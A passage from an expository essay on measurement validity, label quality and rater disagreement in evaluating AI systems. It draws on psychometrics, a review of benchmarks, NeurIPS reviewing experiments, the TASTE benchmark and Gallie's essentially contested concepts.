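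The systematized concept is the version a particular researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. The company might define a helpful answer as one that lets the asker finish a task correctly without further help. This definition favors the pupil's view of helpfulness over the teacher's. It also leaves out people who have no task to finish, such as someone writing about a death in the family. Huang and colleagues included "advice restraint", or knowing when not to give advice, in their definition of emotional support. The leading models turned out to be weakest at this, which the company's definition would have missed.

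An indicator is a procedure for scoring cases. Suppose the company takes 500 questions from its chat records and has three raters score each answer from 1 to 5. It must decide how many questions should be about tax and how many about poetry, and whether the raters should be experts or ordinary users. If it samples questions in proportion to how often people ask them, rare but urgent questions will hardly affect the result.

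Producing the scores requires further value choices. When an answer gives the right dose of a painkiller but no warning about alcohol, a rater has to decide how serious the omission is. The company then has to decide how to combine the ratings. An average lets many pleasant answers make up for a few dangerous ones, and it can hide a change that matters. Huang and colleagues found that advice restraint fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32.

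Adcock and Collier add that work at the lower levels can lead researchers to revise the upper ones. If raters keep giving top marks to ghostwritten school essays, the company may want to rewrite its definition.

They also separate disputes about concepts from disputes about measurement. The teacher who thinks the company has the wrong idea of helpfulness may be right, but that complaint is about the concept. Validity depends on whether the scores capture the definition the company adopted. This separation keeps every argument about a benchmark from becoming an argument about values, but it works only if the company reports its definition with the score. Messick points out that the name of a construct has value implications of its own. When the company advertises "the most helpful assistant", readers will supply their own background concept of helpfulness, and the teacher's complaint applies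 to that claim.

### Five kinds of evidence

Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that researchers had attached to the word "validity". They and Messick treat the usual types of validity as different kinds of evidence for a single judgment, so passing whichever test its makers prefer isn't enough to make a benchmark valid. Five kinds of evidence are especially useful for the company's benchmark.

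Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the whole construct. The company could support the benchmark's content validity by sampling questions from all the main kinds of request and checking with users that nothing important was missing. If 400 of the 500 questions asked for facts while most users wanted help with writing, that would be evidence against it. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds items for a stated purpose in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. When the purpose was changed from "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", another programming language, the tool found far fewer items. A high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of skill in Go.

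To test convergent validity, evaluators compare the scores with other measures of the same construct. If raters prefer the same models whose users later report having finished their tasks, both measures become more credible. By contrast, Diddee and colleagues found that models at the top of a multiple-choice test of knowledge of Hinduism could rank almost last on text-completion items. Such a result doesn't show which measure is at fault, and Cronbach and Meehl note that the problem may lie in either test or in the assumption that there is one construct to measure.

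Discriminant validity requires that scores not depend on things outside the construct. Raters may reward long answers, for example. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put a rough bound on such contamination by squaring a correlation. If helpfulness as defined had nothing to do with length, a correlation of 0.5 between score and length would mean that at least 25 percent of the reliable variation in scores was irrelevant. But longer answers may actually be more helpful, so an experiment would be more convincing. The company could pad some answers with repetition, and if their scores rise, the raters are partly scoring length.

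Predictive validity is how well scores predict a later outcome that matters. Under the company's definition, people who got highly rated answers about a tax form should make fewer mistakes on the form. If they make as many as everyone else, the raters were probably responding to something other than help with the task. The outcome has to fit the definition. Frequent return visits, for instance, could mean that people found the chatbot useful or that its last answer didn't work.

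Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. If a company always releases the model that scores highest on a benchmark and users then get more done, that supports using the benchmark this way. If all the raters are native speakers and the chosen models work badly for people writing in a second language, the harm comes from a gap in the measurement and counts against validity. Messick does not count every bad consequence against validity. If accurate scores lead the company to withdraw a cheap model that poorer customers rely on, the problem is the company's policy, and the benchmark may still be valid. Some specialists object that including consequences makes the concept of validity too broad. Messick replies that values were always part of what scores mean, and that naming them only opens them to debate.

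### Labels as measurements

These ideas reached AI research fairly recently. Jacobs and Wallach applied measurement theory to questions of fairness in 2021, and in 2025 Wallach and colleagues argued that people who evaluate generative AI face the same measurement problems as social scientists. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), Wallach and colleagues want every measurement process to include an "interrogation" stage, in which evaluators examine whether the results are reliable and valid. As Jacobs and Wallach summarize the difference, a measurement is reliable if it can be repeated and valid if it is correct.

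Harvey and colleagues apply this to annotation, the labeling of data. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Teams mostly judge label quality by how much raters agree, which is easy to calculate even without ground truth. But raters can agree because they follow the same bad instruction or share a mistake, like the SpamOrHam voters who took the fake PayPal message for a real one.

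One interviewee had labeled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as insinuations about a woman's sex life. The team chose to label whole exchanges rather than single sentences because that would raise agreement among labelers. An insinuation that a lawyer repeated in several sentences could then count only once, although repetition may well affect the people who hear it. The choice made the labels more reliable but made a count of them a worse measure of how much stereotyping listeners heard.

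Harvey and colleagues trace problems with labels to five sources, which would look like this in the company's benchmark:

- Error: a rater ignores the instructions and gives every answer a 4.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't say whether a correct but rude answer counts as helpful.
- Impossibility: the user asked why some code fails, and the rater can't see the code.
- Subjectivity: raters disagree about blunt advice to leave a job because they value security differently.
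- Identity: the company wanted to know what people prefer, but an AI model supplied the ratings.

The source of disagreement matters because each problem needs a different remedy. More training may help a careless rater, but it won't reveal the missing code. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, even though widespread disagreement more often points to unclear instructions or inadequate data.

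The proposed remedies for subjectivity are better instructions and a more precise labeling scheme. This seems right when the company has a definite standard that raters didn't understand. When raters understood the standard but have different values, stricter instructions will produce agreement by replacing their values with the instruction writer's.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often the makers of benchmarks do this work. The review started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search left 2,189 articles, and an AI model cut these to 522. A group of 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language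 models. For each one, a single expert answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its makers drew.

The review found that 78.2 percent of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure. Of those definitions, 52.2 percent were widely accepted and 47.8 percent were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41 percent of all the articles gave a widely accepted definition. A benchmark of helpfulness can hardly avoid a contested definition, so having one isn't a defect in itself. But readers of such a benchmark need to know which definition it uses, and more than a fifth of the articles gave none.

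There were also weaknesses in how researchers chose items. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3 percent, all the items came from datasets that happened to be available, and in another 27.0 percent, some did. Bean and colleagues mention problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

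Exact matching against an answer key contributed to the score in 81.3 percent of benchmarks, compared with 17.1 percent for AI judges and 13.0 percent for human ratings. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some evidence of construct validity was offered in 53.4 percent, but the reviewers counted articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, so the share with strong evidence is probably smaller.

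The figures depend on judgment. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, so small differences between percentages mean little. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything published since 2024. Even so, evidence from psychology suggests that researchers can use a familiar term without following the practice it names. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns reviewers of studies that use popular benchmarks not to treat popularity as a substitute for validity.

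Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the quality they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, guard against test items appearing in training data, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They illustrate these recommendations with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which they consider generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly valid for "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. For subjective ratings, they advise evaluators to consider the whole distribution, including differences between groups of raters, rather than a single combined figure.

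### Borsboom's objection

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that validity theory has become far too complicated. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Correlations may help researchers find out whether a test meets these conditions, but they do not make the test valid. In the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom also shows little faith in nomological networks, saying that psychology's loosely connected notions would be better described as "nomological sketchwork". Cronbach and Meehl had admitted that the networks were vague, but thought that even a rough one gave a construct some meaning.

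Helpfulness scores may not measure any single attribute, which would be a serious problem for a measure of helpfulness. Suppose beginners give answer A a 5 and experts give it a 2, while beginners give answer B a 3 and experts give it a 4. If 60 percent of the raters are beginners, A averages 3.8 and B averages 3.4, so A ranks higher. If only 40 percent are beginners, B ranks higher, with 3.6 to A's 3.2. The answers are the same in both cases, so the ranking must depend partly on the mix of raters.

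One reply is that an attribute can be real even if it holds only relative to a particular group. Chocolate's toxicity to dogs is real, though chocolate isn't poisonous to people. Similarly, how well an answer enables beginners to finish a task is a real attribute that can cause their ratings. The company can test whether it does by removing a step that beginners need, keeping length and tone the same, and checking whether their ratings fall. So a score for a stated group and definition can meet Borsboom's conditions.

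That reply doesn't justify a score for helpfulness in general when the groups disagree. It also works less well for the fairness of a summary of an abortion debate, because a survey of how many readers call the summary fair doesn't settle whether it is. Borsboom and colleagues seem right that such a survey doesn't measure fairness, and researchers should describe it as a measure of opinion.

Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "validity". Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, discuss how specialists might reach a consensus. Someone who reserves the word for Borsboom's two conditions will still need much of Messick's evidence to decide whether the company should choose its models by these scores.

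### Whatever the test measures

A strict operationalist thinks it is a mistake to search for a hidden attribute, because a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Borsboom's dissertation traces this view to a 1927 work by Bridgman. On this view, helpfulness would be the score on the company's benchmark, and it would make no sense to ask whether the benchmark measured it correctly.

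Cronbach and Meehl use the history of temperature to argue against operationalism, the view that a quality is whatever its test measures. People first judged temperature by touch. Thermometers mostly agreed with touch, but they also gave different observers the same reading and revealed more regular laws, for instance about melting points, so people eventually trusted them over their hands. If "temperature" had meant only "how hot something feels", nobody could have called the thermometer an improvement. Defining helpfulness as whatever a benchmark measures creates the same difficulty. Any change to the benchmark would define a new quality rather than correct an error, and two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders wouldn't disagree, because they would be measuring different qualities.

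A milder version of operationalism avoids this by giving up talk of constructs and listing only what each test predicts. Cronbach and Meehl reply that people who use tests often face situations for which nobody has a correlation. A pension fund that wants a chatbot for its members is in this position if the company's 500 questions were about recipes and homework. The company can accurately report "4.1 on our benchmark" without mentioning helpfulness, but the fund still needs a reason to expect that a model with that score will help someone decide when to retire.

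## How much human judges vary, and what that does to results

A helpfulness score depends partly on who gave the ratings, and organizations tend to underestimate how much. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10 percent. When underwriters priced identical cases independently, the median difference was 55 percent.

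### Bias and noise

Suppose four programmers estimate how long a repair will take. They say 8, 12, 14 and 14 hours, and it takes 10. Their average estimate is 12 hours, so as a group they have a bias of 2 hours. Noise is the spread of the estimates around their own average. Measured as a standard deviation, it is about 2.4 hours here. The mean squared error, a common measure of total error, is the average of the squared distances from the true value. For any set of judgments of one quantity,

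mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In the example, 10 = 4 + 6. Each programmer's error is the group's average error plus the difference between that programmer's estimate and the average estimate. Squaring these sums and averaging them produces a cross term, which vanishes because differences from an average add up to zero. If an evaluator averages the judgments of n independent people, noise² falls to about 1/n of what it was, and the bias doesn't change.

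An evaluator needs the true value to calculate bias but not to calculate noise, and can therefore measure the noise in ratings of short stories without knowing how good the stories are. The evaluator does have to decide which variation is unwanted. If two customers disagree about the shoe shop's offer, each judging it for their own mail, both can be right, and the difference isn't noise. When two raters apply the same definition of helpfulness to the same answer and one gives it a 2 and the other a 5, the difference is usually noise.

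Kahneman and colleagues divide noise by its source. Level noise arises because some raters are stricter than others on average. Pattern noise arises because raters react differently to particular items, as when a generally lenient rater marks down every answer that contains a bulleted list. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that doesn't last, for example when a rater gives an answer a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Friday. The squares add up here too:

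noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The book applies this to a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges set prison sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. Level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, for a total of 3.4 years (the square root of 2.4² + 2.4²). Replacing the harshest and mildest judges would have removed only part of the noise, because judges of average severity also disagreed about which defendants deserved the long sentences.

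How much harm each kind of variation does depends on the design of the evaluation. If every rater scores every chatbot, a strict rater lowers all the scores equally and the ranking stays the same. If each rater scores only one chatbot, a good one can lose because it happened to get the strict raters.

### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators more often report agreement than noise, and raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters label the same 100 emails:

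| | Second rater: spam | Second rater: not spam |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: spam | 5 | 5 |
| First rater: not spam | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 emails, so raw agreement is 0.90. But each of them calls 10 percent of the emails spam. If they had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "spam" on 1 percent of the emails (0.1 × 0.1) and "not spam" on 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), for a chance agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

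κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

This seems a fairer description of raters who agreed on only 5 of the 15 emails that either of them called spam.

The pairs of SpamOrHam votes that Cormack and Kołcz sampled also agreed 90 percent of the time. But about 60 percent of those votes were for spam, so chance agreement was only about 0.52 and kappa is about 0.79. Some statisticians criticize kappa because equally careful raters get a lower value when spam is rare. It is safest to publish the whole table.

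Cohen's kappa works for two raters who both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, allows any number of raters and missing labels, and it can treat the difference between a 4 and a 5 as smaller than the difference between a 1 and a 5. It compares disagreements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 emails, observed disagreement is 0.10. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200, of which 20 are "spam", would differ. That probability is 0.181, so alpha is about 0.45. Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. Those thresholds are conventions, and some comparisons give the correct result with much less agreement.

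### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, has twice tested how consistent its reviewing is. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 percent, which gives a kappa of about 0.33.

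For authors, the result was worse than the 26 percent disagreement rate suggests. One committee accepted 44 papers, and the other rejected half of them. The committees agreed more often on which papers to reject. Of the 122 that the first committee rejected, the second also rejected 101.

In 2021, when submissions had grown more than fivefold to over 9,000, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of them, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its reviews. The organizers' analysis suggested that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary. This is plausible because reviewers are worst at telling apart papers that are all fairly good, and a more selective conference has to make more of those distinctions.

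Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 reviewers' scores had predicted citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers. Citations are only a proxy for quality, so the reviewers may have seen merits that other researchers overlooked. Still, the finding gives no support for treating a slightly higher score as a sign of a better paper.

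### Usability evaluators and second looks

In usability testing, evaluators watch people use a program and list the problems those people have. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) gave four evaluators the same video recordings of four users. Together the evaluators listed 93 problems. All four found 20 percent of these, while 46 percent appeared on only one list. Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe problems, and no problem was chosen by all four.

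Evaluators of the same interface often find different problems, which Hertzum and Jacobsen called the evaluator effect. In *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), they reviewed eleven studies of three methods, one in which evaluators watch users and two in which evaluators inspect the interface themselves. For each pair of evaluators, Hertzum and Jacobsen divided the number of problems both had found by the number that at least one had found. The studies' averages ranged from 5 to 65 percent. Nobody can correct this measure for chance as kappa does, because there is no count of the harmless features that both evaluators rightly ignored. The two researchers blame the disagreement on vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. A company that has one evaluator list the problems before a redesign and another list them afterwards can't tell whether a shorter list means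 a better program.

Discussion can hide how much judges differ, since a problem that someone else has found and described is easy to accept. When Hertzum, Jacobsen and Molich (2002) had usability specialists inspect a website separately and then meet in groups, the specialists felt they largely agreed, although their lists of problems had little in common.

To measure occasion noise, researchers have to give people the same item twice. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had seven experienced software professionals estimate the effort for 60 programming tasks, six of which came up twice over three months. Each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71 percent on average. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) had people label texts again after an interval, and they changed about a quarter of their labels across four kinds of language task. In code review, maintainers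 have similarly rejected code that their projects had already merged.

As with spam labels, asking raters the same question twice helps to separate slips from lasting disagreements between raters. If raters contradict their own earlier verdicts as often as they contradict each other, more training in the standard may not help, and the evaluator needs more ratings.

### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

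Judgments of research proposals are subject to all these kinds of variation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Much of the work went into getting labels that are meaningful even when experts disagree.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, took 93 proposals that human researchers had written for an Anthropic fellowship, inferred questions that might have prompted them, and wrote new proposals answering those questions. Several rounds of selection left 45 questions with three proposals each, or 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed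 their disagreements and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

Since the two pairs never talked to each other, Baig and colleagues could check each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair. This avoids the trap that the usability specialists fell into. The agreement rates were:

| | Weak confidence | Medium confidence | Strong confidence | All |
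|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Two people who pick between two proposals at random will agree half the time, so the researchers' initial 53 percent agreement was barely above chance. The main result, a rise from 53 to 68 percent, compares all judgments before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Over all judgments, agreement didn't rise after discussion. Among confident judgments it rose from 59 to 68 percent, which is encouraging, but each figure rests on about 60 or 70 comparisons and the difference is only about one standard error. Agreement of 68 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, close to the NeurIPS committees' 0.33.

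Baig and colleagues also tried averaging the two partners' original scores, which gave 57 percent. That suggests the conversations did more than cancel out random errors. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the transcripts by their main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct both problems. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which an experiment might settle. In 21 percent, they weighted or combined importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

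For the final benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion, and used that researcher's preference as the label. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

To estimate how well experts would do, the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher who supplied the label. The proposal with the higher score matched the label in 77 percent of the 85 pairs without tied scores. A more common comparison, which uses only outside researchers who had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent but covered only 50 pairs.

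Even a judge that always gave the prevailing view among safety researchers wouldn't score 100 percent against such labels. Suppose the label and the outside verdict each match that view with probability q, independently of each other. They then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 77 percent of the time, q is about 0.87, so the judge would score about 87 percent.

The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and the worst scored 41. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would probably have scored about 60 percent and the worst about 40. The order of the models therefore means very little, and Fable 5's lead is weak evidence of skill. There is some further evidence of skill, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69 percent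 on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, Fable 5 scored only 31 percent when it could see the question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often didn't follow them. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved on these pairs by an average of 17 points. So part of the gap between models and experts reflects a failure to apply the stated standard, which may be easier to correct than poor judgment of research. The researchers behind the 77 percent also had an advantage, because they had discussed each proposal with a colleague and the models worked alone.

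In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare human-written proposals with model-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings, and each kind won about half the time. This is weak evidence that the model's proposals were as good as the human ones, because the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, and raters who choose at random will split about evenly between any two sets of proposals. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise.

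*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste without raters, as computing time saved. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and another AI agent carries them out. A researcher who reaches the same score as an expert in half the computing time is counted as having twice the taste. On eight tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is compatible with the results on TASTE, because Sherburn's models were given a problem and a way of scoring progress on it, whereas the safety researchers were judging which problems were worth working on.

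### What a benchmark of agreed cases leaves out

Baig and colleagues looked for cases where experts agreed, because it is unclear what the right answer should be when they disagree. This was reasonable, since the benchmark would be close to useless otherwise, but it means the score doesn't measure performance on cases where experts disagree.

The team removed the close calls by requiring a gap of two points. For confident researchers comparing proposals that answered different questions, agreement was 64 percent with a gap of at least one point and 79 percent with a gap of at least two. A committee with money for ten projects needs little help rejecting hopeless proposals and spends its time on the ones near the cutoff. A model could do well on TASTE and still be no use for judging those. But the experts might not be able to judge them reliably either, in which case there is nothing to score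 a model against.

The earlier spam example shows the loss more clearly. No filter that treated everyone alike could exceed 96 percent. If a tester drops the messages recipients disagree about because they seem too ambiguous to label, such a filter could reach 100 percent. A filter that learns each user's wishes then has no advantage over one that doesn't, since the tester has removed the only messages on which the two would differ.

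Selecting labels by confidence also gives some researchers more influence than others. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of TASTE's 92 labels, and four supplied none. The confident researchers may have known more about the topics, or they may just express confidence more readily. Outside researchers usually supported their labels, but a model that scored well would still be matching mainly two people's taste.

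The selection didn't remove all the disagreement. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside verdicts went against the label. Fable 5 matched the label on 56 percent of those pairs and on 64 percent of the 63 pairs where the outsiders supported it. With so few pairs, that difference is too small to interpret.

A benchmark can avoid some of these losses by scoring models on the cases where judges agree and publishing the rest with all their ratings, so that readers can see how much of the original task the scores still cover. Baig and colleagues offer their full set of ratings to safety researchers on request.

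### When inconsistency does little harm

The Text Retrieval Conference, which ran the spam evaluations, also tests search engines. Its assessors decide which documents are relevant to a topic, and an engine scores well if it puts relevant documents near the top of its results. Ellen Voorhees, who worked on the conference at the US standards agency NIST, studied whether the choice of assessor affected the outcome. She published her findings in 1998 and, at greater length, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000).

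Voorhees had two more assessors judge documents for topics that the conference had already used. Any two assessors agreed on only 42 to 49 percent of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Voorhees then created 100,000 alternative sets of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors at random for each topic, and used them to rank 33 search systems. The systems' scores changed considerably from set to set, but their order hardly did. The Kendall correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.94, which means that about 16 of the 528 pairs of systems changed places on average.

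A little algebra explains how this is possible. Suppose that a share e of the labels in a spam test is wrong, at random. A filter with true accuracy a gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If labeling errors are random and the test is large enough, a better filter has a higher measured accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Graham-Cumming doubted that testers could separate filters scoring 99.2 and 98.5 percent when 2 percent of the labels might be wrong. If those are the filters' true accuracies, random errors at that rate will lower the measured figures to about 97.2 and 96.6 percent but leave them in the right order. The gap is about seven messages in a test of a thousand, which chance can easily cancel out, but about 620 in the conference's collection of 92,189.

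Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, makes a general argument of this kind. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Part of his explanation is that rankings are more stable than scores. For example, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed almost the same.

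Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that an evaluator who can buy a fixed number of labels, and only wants to find the better of two classifiers, does best to buy one label each for as many items as possible. Evaluators commonly buy several labels per item instead and take a majority vote. With only one label per item, though, an evaluator can't tell how much the raters vary, so it seems wise to label at least a sample twice.

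The argument depends on the errors being unrelated to the systems under comparison. Suppose two spam filters are equally good except that one also catches the fake PayPal messages that many SpamOrHam voters took for real. Each of those catches may be scored as a mistake, and a larger collection will only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking. Raters who favor long answers similarly bias a comparison toward a long-winded chatbot. None of the search systems in Voorhees's study had learned from the assessors who judged them, but developers now train chatbots on human ratings, so a chatbot may have learned to give the kinds of answers that raters wrongly favor.

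The number of judgments behind each score also matters. A search engine's score combines judgments of many documents on dozens of topics, so one assessor's odd verdict has little effect. The NeurIPS committees were choosing among individual papers, each with a handful of reviews. Voorhees's assessors may have been no more consistent than the NeurIPS reviewers, but their errors could cancel out. TASTE has too few pairs for errors to cancel out enough to distinguish models that score so close together.

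A ranking doesn't help someone who needs the score itself. For example, a user can't judge whether it is safe to stop checking the spam folder just from knowing that a filter ranked first out of seventeen.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a ranking's stability by comparing the ranking from all the raters with rankings from many random subsets of them, and averaging the Kendall correlations. Majority voting can do badly on this measure. If an item's label depends on a single vote, leaving out one rater can flip it, and if two systems are close, that flip can reverse their order.

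Their alternative estimates how each rater tends to use the labels, for example how often a strict one marks a correct answer as only partly correct. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability of each quality level for every item, and gives fractional credit based on those probabilities. An item with a 70 percent chance of being correct and a 30 percent chance of being wrong gets 0.7 points. Bonagiri and colleagues show that, for a fixed group of raters, the rankings become stable as the number of items grows if the systems' true scores differ and the statistical model of the raters is right.

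That model assumes that each item has one true quality level, which all the raters are trying to report. This is reasonable when raters judge whether an article supports a sentence in its summary. But when people judge results for their own mail, the method would count anyone with unusual preferences as an unreliable rater.

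## When people disagree because their values differ

A reader comments under a newspaper article about farming, "Anyone who still eats meat is paying for murder." Two raters have to decide whether the comment is toxic. One sees an insult to most of the paper's readers, and the other sees a moral claim that the writer is entitled to state bluntly. Both understood the comment and would give the same verdict next week. More ratings would show how many people take each side, but they wouldn't cancel out an error, because the raters may not have made one.

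### Gallie's contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasts two disagreements about a picture. People who dispute whether the artist used oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, so they know what sort of evidence would settle the matter. People who dispute whether the picture is a work of art may agree on every fact about it and still disagree about what deserves the name. Gallie thought that disputes of the second kind could go on forever and yet be perfectly genuine, with good arguments on each side. He gave seven conditions for a concept that produces them:

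1. People use it to credit someone or something with an achievement they value.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement may change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently and has some grasp of their criteria.
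6. All sides trace their use back to an exemplar, a model whose authority they all accept.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to keep the achievement alive or improve it.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the other two to exclude what he called radically confused concepts, where one word covers two ideas and the argument should stop once someone points this out. He illustrates an essentially contested concept with an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, that has no points or referees. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for accuracy, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. The supporters are still arguing about one game, because all the teams learned it by imitating the same admired players.

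Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, finds the same structure in arguments about what makes a doctor professional. Some people stress the profession's autonomy and others its accountability to the public, and both claim the physician William Osler as a forerunner. Bowker argues that professionalism is complex rather than ill-defined, and that ranking its parts is a moral judgment.

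"High quality" fits Gallie's conditions well when people apply it to short stories, since art is one of his examples. It also fits them when applied to code. Two programmers may admire the same program, one for its brevity and the other for how easily a newcomer can follow it, and then write very different programs modeled on it. "Fair" is close to another of his examples, social justice, which he thought people understood in two main ways, as rewarding merit or as sharing things out so that everyone who cooperates can live decently. If an AI system ranks scholarship applicants by their exam marks, someone with the first idea in mind may call the ranking fair, while someone with the second may object that it ignores which applicants had to work nights.

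"Toxic" is a less certain case. Gallie was writing about achievements, whereas "toxic" condemns, so it has to be treated as the failure of something people value, such as civil discussion. A shared exemplar is also hard to find, since one rater may have a newspaper's letters page in mind and another a group chat where friends trade insults. Raters may just be using one word for rudeness, hostility to a group, and driving others out of a conversation. An evaluator can test this by asking about each separately. If the raters then agree on everything, the concept was confused. If they agree that the comment about meat is rude and will drive a few people away, but still disagree about whether that makes it toxic, they are weighing the parts differently.

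Ambiguity and vagueness are easier to deal with than contested concepts. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Java", for example, can mean coffee or a programming language, and the confusion ends when the speaker says which. A vague word has no exact boundary. No particular word count makes an answer "long", but if an evaluator sets the limit at 500 words, most raters will apply it without complaint. If the evaluator says that moral accusations are never toxic, however, some raters will object that this is wrong, which marks "toxic" as a contested concept. Gallie notes that contested concepts are also liable to be ambiguous and vague, so clear definitions are still worth writing to see how much disagreement remains.

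He thought that arguing about such concepts could be worthwhile. In his example, a brilliant performance by the fast bowlers might rightly win over a wavering supporter of another team, even if that team's other supporters were only impressed. If he is right, a rater who changes a verdict after a discussion may not have been mistaken before it.

### The argument against single labels

Most datasets nevertheless give each item one label, usually the majority's. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked this practice in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), where they called the idea of one correct label for every item a myth and treated disagreement among raters as information. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that aren't mistakes. One can set out the argument against single labels in four steps:

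1. Raters disagree in stable ways.
2. On some of the items they disagree about, no further fact would settle the matter.
3. A single label therefore misreports those items.
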